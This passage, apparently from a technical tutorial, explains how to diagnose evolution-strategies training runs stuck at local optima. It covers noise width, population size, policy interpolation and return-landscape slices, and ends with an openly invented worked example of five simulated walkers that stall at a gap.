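A larger population makes a ranked update more reliable but hardly changes its average direction, so it should not free a search from a local optimum of J. It does help if the updates are mostly noise, as they probably were for the small language model that got worse with 8 copies and improved with 64. It can also end a plateau by sampling a rare success. If one perturbed network in 10,000 succeeds, an update with 512 networks has a 5 per cent chance of including at least one success, and an update with 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance.

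### Finding a better policy and training on from it

If another policy of the same size scores higher on the same reward, the run isn't stuck because the network is too small or because the reward favours the unwanted behaviour. POET produced such policies for the frozen walkers. Other ways to find one are to remove a reward term during training, use another algorithm, or imitate a hand-written controller.

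If a larger network succeeds where a smaller one failed, the smaller one may still have been large enough to represent a solution, because size also affects the search. On three simulated bodies, Sullivan and colleagues found that deeper networks had sharper or lower peaks of return. The total number of parameters may matter less than how many of them affect the score. Nisioti and colleagues varied that number on a test surface with 128 parameters. With the deepest valleys, ES found the best peak in all 24 runs when up to 16 parameters affected the score, in 17 when 32 did, and in none when 64 did.

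The next step is to continue ES from the better policy with the settings of the stuck run. If the policy keeps its score, the original search failed because of where it started or the route it took. If it returns to the unwanted behaviour, the noise may be too wide for that policy or the learning rate too high. Repeating the test with only one of them lowered at a time shows which one is responsible. Comparing J for both policies also helps, because a policy with a higher return can have perturbed copies that score worse.

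### Interpolating between the stuck policy and a good one

Interpolation tests policies along the straight line between two sets of parameters:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_stuck + t · θ_good

where t runs from 0 to 1. If the return rises all the way, the stuck policy is not at a local optimum, because a small step along the line would improve it. The search has simply missed that direction.

A valley of low return on the line between two policies is weaker evidence that a run is stuck. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) interpolated between policies trained with TD3 on simulated robots. They usually found regions of very low return between policies from different runs, even when both policies were good, but almost none between policies from the same run, even when at least 100,000 updates separated them.

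One reason for such valleys is that reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, changes its parameters but not its behaviour, so the line between a good network and a reordered copy can cross a valley. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a curved path may also avoid a valley that blocks the straight one.

The test is more informative if the good policy was trained from the stuck one, for example on easier courses. For ES, the return at each point on the line between them should also be averaged over copies perturbed at the training σ, because a policy can be a local optimum at one noise level and not at another. Ahmed and colleagues found this on Hopper when they varied the noise in the actions. Without noise, the return curved downwards in about 85 per cent of directions around one poor policy. With strong noise, it curved downwards detectably in almost none, and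 it rose steadily along the line to a better policy. They found no such effect on HalfCheetah.

### Maps of the return around a policy

Sullivan and colleagues plotted the return of policies near ones trained with PPO. For each environment, they chose two random directions, scaled them to the size of the network's weights, and tested a grid of policies along those directions. Easy tasks had broad peaks, while games with rare rewards were mostly flat or extremely noisy. The plots looked similar when they trained 18 new agents on each of four tasks.

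Sullivan and colleagues also found cliffs along the policy gradient, where the return holds steady or rises briefly and then drops sharply. To check that these were real, they trained a little further from 12 policies near cliffs and 12 others. With one group of settings, A2C lost 7.0 per cent of its return near cliffs and gained 4.4 per cent elsewhere. PPO's return changed by at most 0.4 per cent in any test. They take this as evidence that PPO avoids cliffs, but PPO hardly improved the other policies either, so it may just have changed the policies less than A2C did.

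Rahn and colleagues took 600 policies trained with TD3, SAC and PPO, and tried 1,000 alternative single updates from each. Policies with similar average returns differed greatly in how often an update sharply lowered their return. For some, roughly 10 per cent of updates cut the return by more than half. The failing robots usually moved normally until one sudden misstep. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) adds that ending an episode when a robot falls creates further discontinuities in the return. A score curve that is jagged but flat overall can therefore come from a policy that is close to falling, and a single evaluation does not describe such a policy well.

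*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang et al., 2023) estimates the smoothness of the objective from samples to detect when training has reached a region too rough for gradients to be useful. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) penalises policies whose predicted returns have heavy tails, to try to steer PPO away from regions where updates have erratic results. The standard deviation of returns after an update fell from 799 to 196 on Walker2D but rose from 265 to 413 on HalfCheetah.

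Nisioti and colleagues applied similar measurements to ES. They took only trained networks that already solved their task and perturbed copies of them by increasing amounts until half the copies failed. ES networks tolerated a median of 3.9 times as much perturbation as PPO networks across 13 settings.

### What a two-dimensional slice leaves out

In a network with 2,800 parameters, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given direction. A slice along two random directions will therefore almost certainly miss the change in the weights that would start a jump. Hämäläinen and colleagues conclude that random slices often miss problems but seldom show ones that don't exist. A smooth slice is poor evidence that the landscape is easy. A slice with several peaks is better evidence that it is hard, though a straight slice can also show two peaks by crossing a single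 curved ridge twice.

The scale of the axes also matters, because zooming in or out can make the same slope look gentle or steep. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the scale by hand for each environment. With σ = 0.1, the walker's perturbed networks lie about 5.3 units from the centre, but a slice that extends one σ along each axis reaches only 0.14 units.

Most slices also show the return of single policies instead of J. Estimating J by averaging over 100 perturbed copies at each point of a 31 by 31 grid would take 96,100 episodes, about as many as 188 updates with 512 networks each.

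The published examples may be unusually clear. Nisioti and colleagues open their paper with slices from CartPole, in which ES keeps both of two alternating tasks and PPO does not move. They report that the results are less clear across all ten settings, and that ES was the method most often stuck when the actions were reversed.

### A constructed diagnosis: five walkers at 18 points

The following example uses the reward and training settings of the frozen walkers, but its results are invented. All five seeds stayed at about 18 points from update 500, when σ was still 0.06, until training stopped at update 5,000, with σ at its minimum of 0.01. The tests are ordered from least to most compute.

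1. **Watch the episodes.** All five walkers stop at the first gap. If they had got further and then fallen, they would already be able to cross some gaps, and the question would be what goes wrong later.
2. **Add up the rewards.** Standing at the gap earns 18 points and a full crossing about 300, so standing is not the true optimum if the gap is passable. If it were impassable, the search would have done nearly as well as possible.
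3. **Score 512 copies twice.** The scores match exactly, because the terrain is fixed and the policy deterministic. This rules out noisy returns. With σ = 0.01, every copy stops at the gap and scores within half a point of the others. With σ = 0.1, 470 stop there and 42 fall in, scoring about −82. The final noise was too narrow to reveal much, but wider noise reveals only failures. If most attempts had succeeded, the search should have been able to leave.
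4. **Vary the noise and the population.** Training continues from the stuck policy with σ fixed at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The score returns to 18 at the first three widths and falls below zero at 0.4. With σ = 0.1, none of 5,120 copies gets across, so the success rate is probably below 0.06 per cent. A rise at one of these widths would have pointed to the noise schedule, and a rise with more copies to unreliable updates or rare successes.
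5. **Look for a better policy.** A network of the same size learns on narrow gaps that gradually widen, and then scores 240 on the original course. The gap is therefore passable and the network large enough. If this had failed, both questions would remain open, and the next test would be to imitate a controller that can cross.
6. **Continue from the better policy.** With σ = 0.01, it keeps its score and slowly improves to 250. With σ = 0.1, it slides back to standing at the gap within 300 updates, even with a lower learning rate. At that width its copies average −40, compared with about 10 for copies of the stuck policy.
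7. **Interpolate.** The return drops to about −80 between the two policies. This adds little, because they come from different runs. A steady rise would have overturned the diagnosis.

The five runs reached a local optimum while the noise was still wide, and narrowing the noise after that removed most of their remaining chance of escape. Keeping σ at 0.1 would not have solved the problem, because ES cannot maintain a policy that crosses the gap at that noise width. The results support training on easier gaps first and narrowing the noise once the walker can jump.
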